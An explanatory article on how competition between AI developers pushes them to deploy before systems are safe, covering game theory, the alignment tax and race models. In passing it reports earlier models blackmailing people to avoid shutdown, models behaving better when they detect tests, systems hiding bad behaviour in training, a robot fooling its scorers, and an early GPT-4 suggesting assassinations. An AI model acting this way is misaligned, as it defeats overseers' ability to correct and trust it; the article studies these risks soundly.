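# Competitive Pressure to Deploy Transformative AI Before It Is Safe

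## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete for customers, staff and investment. This competition may lead a company to deploy a very powerful system before it is safe, even if the company knows how to make it safe. This is a problem of incentives and rules, distinct from the engineering problem of building a safe system.

Suppose a company is close to finishing the most powerful AI system in the world. It has a safety method that works but takes four months to apply, and a rival is three months behind. If the company applies the method and the rival does not, the rival finishes a month ahead and the world gets an unsafe system anyway. If the company also skips the method, it keeps its lead but builds the unsafe system itself.

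If both companies apply the safety method, the leader finishes in four months and the rival in seven, so the leader keeps its three-month lead. Applying the method makes the leader lose its place only if the rival doesn't apply it too, and the leader has to choose without knowing what the rival will do.

### The terms

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, roughly defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the essay's more detailed definition, a system can qualify in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or over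 half of its total wages, for about what it costs to employ people. Or it could be a technology like surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive the change directly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can, whereas transformative AI may lack many human abilities. Defining the term by effects suits a discussion of incentives, because the size of the potential gain is what tempts companies to hurry.

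*Alignment* is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) calls this the control problem, and pairs it with the political problem of getting the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. The company in the opening case has solved alignment, at least for its own system, but still has a hard decision to make. The *alignment tax* is the time, money or performance it would give up to make the system aligned. Bostrom's examples are a control method that needs six more months of work once everything else is running, and a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can absorb such a tax and stay in front, but one in a close race may not be able to.

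"Safe" needs a threshold, since no system carries zero risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) offers a usable one. Most people should find the risk of harm tolerable, given how bad the harm would be, and the evidence for that risk estimate should be acceptable too. A company that skips its tests has deployed too early by this standard, even if the system later turns out to be harmless.

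*Deployment* means putting a system to real use. This includes releasing it to the public, but a company can also use a system for its own coding and research long before any customer sees it. If the system is dangerous, the danger starts with that internal use. Customers who see a product fail will pay less for the next one, which normally discourages companies from selling bad products, but customers can't react to a system nobody has sold them. Askell and colleagues argue that market feedback also hardly matters if a sudden leap in capability produces a system whose value to its owner lies in undermining competitors or seizing resources.

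The *first-mover advantage* is the extra gain from arriving before rivals. An early company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win users who then find it hard to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may not exist in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its experience of the market and wait until the regulations are clear, and some business scholars think that coming late is often the better position. This matters because if coming second is only a small disadvantage, the company in the opening case takes its four months and the problem disappears. An AI race may also be a contest to stay ahead that never ends, in which case the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the leading companies are close together.

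An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger both the driver who chose the car and pedestrians who had no part in that choice. The driver can punish the manufacturer by buying another make next time, but the pedestrians need a court or a regulator. For very large disasters even a court is not enough, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds that amount, a worse disaster costs the company no more, so a company that considers only its own finances will give the worst outcomes too little weight.

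In a *race to the bottom*, each party lowers its standards because the others do or might. One company cuts back its testing to move faster. This lowers its rivals' chances of finishing first, so they cut back theirs, and the first company has gained nothing and has a reason to cut again. In a *race to the top*, good safety practice helps a company attract staff or customers or improve its reputation, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. Standard economics gives some support to this hope, since buyers who prefer safe products will pay more for them if they can tell which ones are safe, but this is hard to tell with complex AI systems.

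### Careful or Fast

A simple game formalizes the incentives. Two firms each choose whether to be Careful or Fast without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the outcome's overall value to each firm, with Firm A's number first.

| | Firm B: Careful | Firm B: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A: Careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A: Fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B is Careful, Firm A gets 3 by being Careful and 4 by being Fast. If Firm B is Fast, Firm A gets 0 by being Careful and 1 by being Fast. Firm A therefore does better by being Fast whatever Firm B does. The same reasoning applies to Firm B, so both choose Fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were Careful.

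The outcome in which both firms choose Fast is still stable because it is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. A firm that switched to Careful alone would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Both firms choosing Careful is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to Fast alone. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950.

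Trusting the rival does not make Careful the better choice. Suppose Firm A thinks there is a probability *q* that Firm B will be Careful. Being Careful is then worth 3*q* to Firm A, and being Fast is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1. Fast is better by one point whatever *q* is, even if Firm A is certain that Firm B will be Careful. Enforcement does help, because any penalty on Fast of more than one point makes Careful the better choice whatever the rival does. A promise without enforcement leaves the payoffs unchanged, and each firm would do best by having its promise believed and then breaking it.

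If a disaster would badly hurt the firm that caused it, the payoff for being the only Fast firm could fall from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| | Firm B: Careful | Firm B: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A: Careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm A: Fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a Careful rival, Careful now yields 3 and Fast yields 2. Against a Fast rival, Fast still yields 1 and Careful still yields 0. Both firms being careful is therefore now an equilibrium, and both being fast remains one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates it with the same payoffs. The expected payoff is 3*q* for Careful and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for Fast, so a firm should be careful if *q* is above one half,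 meaning it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. The firms need assurance about each other, for instance a way to inspect each other's testing. Once they have it, neither has a reason to cheat, so no punishment is needed.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game like the stag hunt depends on how bad a disaster would be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, calculates the threshold. Its players are two countries, each assumed to direct its own companies, but the arithmetic also applies to firms. The winner of the race gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss *c* from disaster.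 Accelerating alone therefore gains a player (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but exposes it to the loss *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game when it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, the gain is 2, so an expected loss of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma and a loss of 3 makes it a coordination game.

In this comparison, *c* includes only the harm that the player itself would suffer. If a disaster ruined a great many bystanders but left the firm untouched, the lone fast firm's payoff would still be 4. The harm to bystanders is an externality, and it is why the public has a stake in the game. When the firms fail to cooperate on safety, bystanders lose along with them. In other settings, a failure to cooperate often benefits everyone else. In a price war, for example, both firms would like to keep prices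 high, and their customers are better off because they can't.

People disagree about which game AI companies are in. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the usual label and uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose a country loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its opponent if it gets them first. A country that builds alone then gains 1, and if both build, each loses 1 and neither gains anything. That is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to *use* the weapons is, on a few assumptions, a stag hunt, because each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. One technology can produce both games, depending on the decision, and it would not be surprising if building a powerful AI system and deploying it were also different games.

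The firms may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Firm A thinks it is exaggerated and still assigns a payoff of 4 where Firm B assigns 2. Firm A will be Fast whatever Firm B does. If Firm B knows this, it is choosing between payoffs of 0 and 1, so it will be Fast too, despite its worry. One sceptic is enough to break the careful equilibrium, and having more competitors makes a sceptic more likely. Bostrom expected that a large enough pool of developers near the frontier would include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

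### Where the worry came from

The idea first took academic form at Oxford, where Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, mathematically modelled teams that can win a race by skimping on precautions. Bostrom's essay on openness followed four years later. By 2019 people at AI companies were also writing about the problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) acknowledged that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to under-invest in safety. In 2022 Karnofsky popularised the name *deployment problem* for the question of what a developer near powerful AI should do, given that rivals may be less careful, and compared the situation to racing through a minefield. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Science*, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*,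 that without better safety methods developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who will take the risk.

The problem became a public matter in September 2026, when people in the AI industry began to describe it in these terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel, 2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*,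 2026). These statements fit both games equally well, because in each table both firms prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, and a firm gains when its rival slows down, whatever it plans to do itself.

Nobody can observe the real payoffs directly, so the evidence about them is indirect. Mathematical models show which assumptions make a race dangerous. Experimenters have put people and language models into simulated races and recorded their choices. AI companies now have a record of what they tested, postponed or dropped when a competitor was close behind, and older industries have a much longer one. Companies' promises to hold back test whether assurance is enough, and laws that bind every developer test enforcement.

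## Why a working alignment method would not settle the matter

The company in the opening case had a safety method that worked and was still tempted to skip it. Karnofsky's deployment problem describes much the same dilemma for any developer close to building powerful AI. If the developer deploys in haste, it may cause a global disaster. If it waits, someone less careful may deploy first and cause one anyway. Even if its own system turns out to be both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else's. Karnofsky compares the situation to running through a minefield where a single mine can endanger all the runners, so a developer that makes no mistakes may still suffer a disaster caused by another. A working alignment method would help, provided that every developer had it and took the time to use it.

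Alignment research can prevent a disaster only if several conditions are met before anyone deploys a dangerous system without a working alignment method. A method must exist, and every developer able to build such a system must know it, be able to accept the delay and loss of performance it causes, and apply it. Someone must also check that it has worked. Research supplies the method and may also reduce the delay and loss of performance or make the method easier to check. Whether developers use it depends on what they gain and lose by doing so.

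Getting every developer to apply a working alignment method would be difficult. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of applying it, independently of one another, all ten would do so only about 60% of the time. A single lapse is fatal only if one unsafe system can do damage that the safe ones can't contain. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers will together have enough power, at any given time, to stop the careless ones or limit the damage, which wouldn't require every developer to be careful.

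### Having the method and sharing it

Something like a working alignment method exists for today's models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports that each new generation of the company's Claude models did better on its main alignment test between May and November 2025, and that models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Earlier models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown, but fairly simple additions to the training data reduced that kind of behaviour to roughly zero. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand a model's work. He expects that many current techniques will no longer work as they do now once systems do things their developers can't follow, and he regards that problem as unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes models becoming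 better aligned as they become more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

Knowledge of the method also has to reach everyone who needs it. In an earlier essay, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that researchers should share progress on alignment freely, since everybody benefits when AI is better aligned. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) caution in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that some findings that make a system safer also help people build more capable ones, so publishing them may speed up the race. They suggest that researchers might share such findings only with people who work on safeguards, but concede that this would often be a bad idea, because secrecy makes research harder to check and build on. Secrecy would also leave some developers without the method. Companies also have a commercial motive for it, since a technique that makes a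 model follow instructions makes the model a better product.

### The alignment tax

A developer that knows the method still needs extra time to apply it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated the delay in *Aligning adds time* (2017). He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that is less. By that estimate, if the corner-cutters need one year, the careful project finishes at least six months after them, which is longer than the leader's three-month lead in the opening case.

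Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy with engineering. Most of a rocket's cost goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has paid a hundred times as much per line for code that is almost free of bugs. People who don't fully understand a system can't tell in advance which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of it. A careful project would also stop for human approval at important steps, and people are slow. These comparisons make some delay very likely, but they are much weaker evidence of how long it would be. A project with well-tested tools might have a shorter delay than Yudkowsky estimated.

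The phrase *alignment tax* came later. Wiktionary's first recorded use is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and having one that is competent. In 2022, the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, wrote that they wanted a procedure without such a tax, because a tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

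Leike separates three kinds of cost:

- A *performance tax* makes the aligned model worse at something. One way to measure it is the extra computing needed to restore the lost quality. If the model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.
- A *development tax* is the money and labour that alignment takes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
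- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. With the data and code from that effort to reuse, OpenAI later needed about three.

A delay can make a developer lose its lead, and a performance tax can hurt it after release. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He warns that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be the reason.

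A company without rivals would also dislike the alignment tax, because customers pay less for a weaker model and each day of delay loses sales. Competition adds the risk of losing those customers permanently. A developer can afford a much higher tax on a system that doesn't compete for customers. For example, Leike imagines using AI to do the alignment research for the next model, at a cost of 1% of that model's development budget. A 1,000% tax on this work would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget.

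*Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses to the tax. People can reduce it by finding better methods, or they can get developers to bear it, by persuasion or by an arrangement under which all of them bear it together. Technical research does the first. If the tax becomes low enough, the second gets easier, but unless the tax falls to zero, someone still has to bear it.

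### Applying it and checking the result

Developers who believe that skipping a working alignment method would kill them too seem to have the best possible reason to apply it. But some developers think the danger is small, and others may apply only the part of the method that customers notice. Karnofsky points out that making a system safe enough to sell could take different work, and much less of it, than making it robustly safe. Developers can train a model out of visibly bad behaviour, but this may teach it to hide the behaviour until people can no longer stop it.

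Others can also undo a careful developer's safety work if the developer publishes its model or a thief copies it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone trying to create a pandemic virus. Leike says it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that is just as intelligent as the original.

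Checking whether a system is aligned is difficult even for a developer who wants an honest answer. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to pick up objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which convinced the people scoring it that it was holding the object. They worry most about a system that deliberately behaves well in training so that its developer will deploy it. At Anthropic, one AI model puts another in tempting situations and a third judges how it behaves. Leike considers this the best measure available, but very imperfect. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic found and removed one set of training data that had made a Claude model much more likely to do so. Leike thinks the effect is small compared with the progress in alignment.

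A company under pressure can save time by shortening these checks, and outsiders will find this hard to notice. Guest and colleagues recommend external auditors, who have less incentive to conclude that a system is ready. They also worry about "safety-washing", in which a company does safety work mainly for its reputation. Because many techniques make a model both safer and more useful, an outsider may struggle to tell which purpose the work served.

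Competition also limits the time developers have for safety work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, describes how a leading developer can "burn" its lead by using the time for safety. He notes that this gives the developer only as much extra time as its lead, which may be short when everyone is hurrying. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for the others to use, but the remaining developers still create the risk it wanted to avoid.

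### The dangerous valley

Research that improves an alignment method without perfecting it can leave the public worse off. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. Even a selfish developer would find a badly aligned system too risky to release. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to release. In between, the risk is low enough for the developer to accept but still too high for everyone else.

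Suppose that releasing a system earns society 40, of which its developer gets 10. If the system fails, society loses 1,000, of which the developer bears 50. At a 30% chance of failure, the developer expects 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −5, from release, so it holds back and society gets 0.

Now suppose researchers halve the chance of failure to 15%. The developer expects 10 − 0.15 × 50, or 2.5, and releases the system. Although the system is safer, its release lowers society's expected result from 0 to 40 − 0.15 × 1,000, or −110. If further research cuts the chance of failure to 3%, the developer still releases the system, and society's expected result rises to 40 − 0.03 × 1,000, or 10.

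With these numbers, the developer releases whenever the chance of failure is below 20%, but society gains only when it is below 4%. The valley is the range between 4% and 20%, where the developer releases even though society expects to lose. The expected loss is largest just below 20%, at about 160.

The developer in this example releases too early because it gets a quarter of the benefit and bears only a twentieth of the harm. The example has no rival so far, and a monopolist would respond to this externality in the same way.

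If holding back means that a rival goes first, and the developer loses 8 when that happens, then holding back is worth −8 instead of 0. At a 30% chance of failure, release is worth −5, so the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back.

| Chance of failure | Developer's expected result from release | Society's expected result from release | Developer's choice with no rival | Developer's choice if waiting costs it 8 |
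|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | −260 | Hold back | Release |
| 15% | 2.5 | −110 | Release | Release |
| 3% | 8.5 | 10 | Release | Release |

The rival raises the risk the developer will accept from 20% to 36%. In this example, the rise is this large mostly because the developer bears so little of the harm. If it had to bear the full 1,000, it would accept a risk of 1% without the rival and 1.8% with it. Making developers pay for the harm would greatly reduce the risk they accept even if they kept racing, though a real company can't pay more than it owns.

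Rivalry also changes the value of imperfect research. Without a rival, cutting the risk from 30% to 15% lowers society's expected result by 110, because it leads the developer to release the system. With a rival, the developer releases in both cases, so the same research raises society's expected result by 150, from −260 to −110. Someone who thinks the race is already on therefore has little reason to fear that partial progress will make things worse, at least for a system that a developer would deploy anyway. Guest and colleagues also call alignment research extremely valuable, but they want other measures alongside it, such as licences that would let a regulator block a release.

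The example also assumes that the developer estimates the risk accurately. A developer that believes the chance of failure is 15% when it is 30% will release even without a rival, and Guest and colleagues note that uncertainty could cause a developer to enter the valley unwittingly. The same choice can arise as early as training.

### If safety pays for itself

All this assumes that alignment puts a company at a disadvantage. If aligned systems were also better products, companies would compete to align them, and some evidence suggests that they are. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Leike, who reports the comparison, adds that alignment training has sometimes raised scores on standard tests. A model trained to help is easier to use than one that only continues a text, so alignment improved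 performance for most customers.

But customers reward the alignment they notice. Leike's comparison didn't count content restrictions or other safeguards, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows how unsafe a very helpful model can be. The company first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only then to avoid harm. An outside tester found that the early version tried to satisfy any request, however terrible. When he posed as an opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Guest and colleagues, who recount this, add that nobody has suggested OpenAI ever meant to release that version. Customers would have rewarded the first round of training, but the second was meant mainly to protect other people.

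Some dangerous defects might also appear only rarely, or only once a system had real power. The developer would lose no sales from them before the disaster, so it has little commercial reason to look for them. A low alignment tax on today's models also doesn't show that the tax will stay low. Leike expects current techniques to fail on more capable systems, and nobody can measure the alignment tax of a replacement that doesn't exist yet.

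The objection does hold if every part of safety, including protection against rare disasters, leaves a developer no worse off or better off. Competition would then push developers in the right direction. Making the disadvantage small, but not zero, would help much less. Karnofsky considers a case in which safe systems take about 10% more effort than dangerous ones and still finds it "nerve-wracking", because so many developers could skip the extra work.

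### If the first aligned system protects everyone

Perhaps not every developer has to be careful. The first powerful aligned system might find and repair security holes before a dangerous system could use them. It might also help governments detect dangerous projects, or speed up alignment research for everyone else. Competition from safe systems of similar power would also make it harder for unsafe ones to make money or gain allies. Karnofsky calls this defensive deployment, and wants developers to act urgently once they have a system they can trust. If this defence works, one success may be enough, and the odds for ten developers matter much less.

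An aligned system can protect the world from unsafe ones only if it arrives first, or at least before they are strong enough to do great harm. The alignment tax makes this less likely because it falls on the careful developer. Defence also has to be possible. Nielsen doubts that it always will be, since some fairly simple weapons are very hard to defend against, and a sudden advance may leave institutions no time to adapt. Protection is more plausible against hacking than against an engineered virus, because repaired software stays repaired whoever attacks it. If protecting the world means shutting down other people's projects, the system's owner also needs either legal authority or the power to act without it, and alignment provides neither.

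The hope of becoming the protector can also make the race worse. Carlsmith imagines two countries competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. One puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds the system first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing then lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the competitor is certain to rush, but raises it by forty if the competitor would have waited. Being the safer of the two is a good reason to rush only when the competitor can't be persuaded to slow down. Each country may also believe that it is the safer one, and at least one of them would be wrong.

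Defensive use of AI could still do much good and would reduce the number of careless developers who pose a serious threat. It works best when careful developers have a comfortable lead, which is also when they can most easily accept the alignment tax.

### If alignment is the harder problem

Yudkowsky would say that incentives are the wrong place to start. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that practically all of the difficulty lies in building a system powerful enough to change the world's situation without killing everyone, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors at all. On this view, developers who cooperated perfectly but had no alignment method would still build a system that killed them.

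Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think current methods won't produce a solution. On the book's website, *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* says that people could in principle build an aligned superintelligence, but that the present approach looks like a dead end because developers train AI systems without understanding how they work inside. The page also rejects the argument that companies must build more powerful systems to study alignment, saying that existing models already show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades.

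This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that slowing down is enough. It doesn't make governance useless, though, and the people who press it hardest don't claim that it does. An earlier essay by Carlsmith describes the strategy of MIRI's leaders as a global pause on advanced AI, which is about as ambitious as governance gets, and then enhancing human intelligence so that more able people can solve alignment. The harder alignment is, the longer the pause has to last, and the greater the danger if one country or company breaks it.

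Alignment would also take time on a more hopeful view. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the future alignment research, but argues that how much time they have will still matter. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could together reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. His estimate suggests that the two efforts depend on each other, but it doesn't separate their effects.

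Governance can't replace technical research, however. A pause gives researchers more time, but they still have to work out what to try. An inspector can't certify a system as safe if nobody knows how to test it. A law that requires developers to use a reliable alignment method amounts to a ban until someone finds one, and meanwhile everyone goes without the benefits of safe advanced AI. Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint but disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to largely give up technical research and pursue restraint instead.

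### When every system is aligned

Even if every developer applied a perfect alignment method in time, a developer may intend harm, and its system would do what it intends. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, a "principal" being the party an agent acts for. A totalitarian government could use aligned AI for mass surveillance or to entrench its power. Better alignment would make the system more useful to such a government and remove the fear of accidents that might otherwise hold it back.

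Well-meaning developers would also have to settle who controls the most powerful systems. A company or country that built them first might gain lasting military and economic dominance. If AI could do nearly all paid work, most people would lose the bargaining power they get from being able to withhold their labour, and would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the systems.

Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of the world brings harmful abilities along with useful ones, as quantum mechanics helped lead to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. Armies and some open-source groups may not want the safeguards that commercial companies put on their models, and could build systems aligned with their own wishes. Such a system could design a deadly virus if instructed to.

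## Mathematical models of a single race

The two-firm game allows only two choices and takes its payoffs as given. A race model instead uses each team's ability, how much speed it can gain by taking risks, and how much it minds losing to derive how much safety the team will choose. Many later models build on the one that Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016.

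### Capability, safety and enmity

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 70%, instead of the 40% it would have been if the more capable team had won.

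A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival winning safely. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't have to involve hostility. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to rival states and points out that enmity also depends on the technology. A slightly better fighter jet gives a country little reason to cut corners, even against a bitter enemy. For companies, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that enmity may be low if the first-mover advantage is small.

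Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Since precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If the more capable of two teams takes every precaution and the other takes none, the less capable team wins only 19% of the time when *µ* is 10, but always wins when *µ* is 1 or less. Raising *µ* or lowering enmity makes the race safer, whatever the teams know about one another. When *µ* is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

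Real markets are seldom as absolute as a model in which the team with the highest score always wins and every other team then stops. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much this matters. In Gan's model, each lab sets the share of its computing power that it spends on making its AI more capable, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize without guaranteeing it. A lab that arrives one year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time. With three labs, the resulting speed of the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 49% if the prize depends half as strongly on arrival dates, and to 12% if a lottery decides the winner.

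The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these levels are only illustrative. The labs in this model hurry not only because of the prize but also because each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. The prize and this externality amplify each other, so the share of the extra risk attributed to the prize depends on which one Gan removes first. The prize explains about 91% of the extra risk from racing if Gan removes it first, but 39% if Gan removes the externality first.

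### When each team knows its rival's capability

With two teams and public capabilities, a short derivation gives the result. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* provided that the leader's AI works, so it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then expects almost exactly *s* − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. Undercutting the leader pays when

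*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore settles at a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The trailing team would overtake it if it chose more safety, and choosing less would add to the risk for no gain, since it is already winning.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. In the second case, the trailing team expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, from letting the leader win, and 0.4 − 0.2, also 0.2, from undercutting it. The trailing team gains nothing by undercutting, so the leader doesn't need to lower its safety further. A leader can choose complete safety without giving the trailing team a reason to undercut it only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, *e*.

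Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same safety level for the leader and add that the trailing team chooses (1 − *e*) times as much safety as the leader. When enmity (*e*) is 1, the trailing team takes no precautions at all. It loses the race and its AI never gets built, but its recklessness still matters because its readiness to take over keeps the leader under pressure.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, through a race to the bottom. But in their model, each team chooses only once. A real company could become more careful after a frightening test result, or slow down if its rival does too. Models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms choose their speed at every date, allow for such responses.

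### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The first condition could apply to a real AI company, which knows what staff and computers it has but may not know how hard the problem is or whether its approach will work.

With *n* teams that know nothing, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In both cases the level can't exceed 1. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

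| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but in the third row, making private knowledge public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The body of the paper acknowledges that this can happen when enmity and *µ* are both low.

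When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes large risks because it expects to be behind. It can win only if all its rivals are weak too, so the dangerous races are those in which every team is weak. When capabilities are public, close races are dangerous, whether the teams are strong or weak. As *µ* rises, races in which every team is weak become rare faster than close races do. With enmity of 1 and *µ* of 4, the risk is 8% if capabilities are private and 23% if they are public.

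Emery-Xu and colleagues change this result by adding luck, so that the team with the higher score usually wins but can lose. A team that leads by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* becomes very large, the effect of luck disappears and the model approaches the original one.

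Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because a team that cuts its precautions can no longer be sure of winning. It also favours openness, since public capabilities are then safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. With enmity of 0.9 and *µ* of 1.44, private capabilities become safer above a decisiveness of about 6, at which a team with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Even with no luck at all, secrecy adds little safety in this example, because the original formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

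Luck reduces risk-taking more when teams know each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are level cut precautions to gain a tiny lead, but they have much less reason to do so if luck means that a tiny lead no longer decides the race. A team that knows only its own capability does not respond to a particular rival, so a little luck hardly changes its choice. Knowing its rival's capability also lets a team that is far behind see that it has no chance and stop taking risks.

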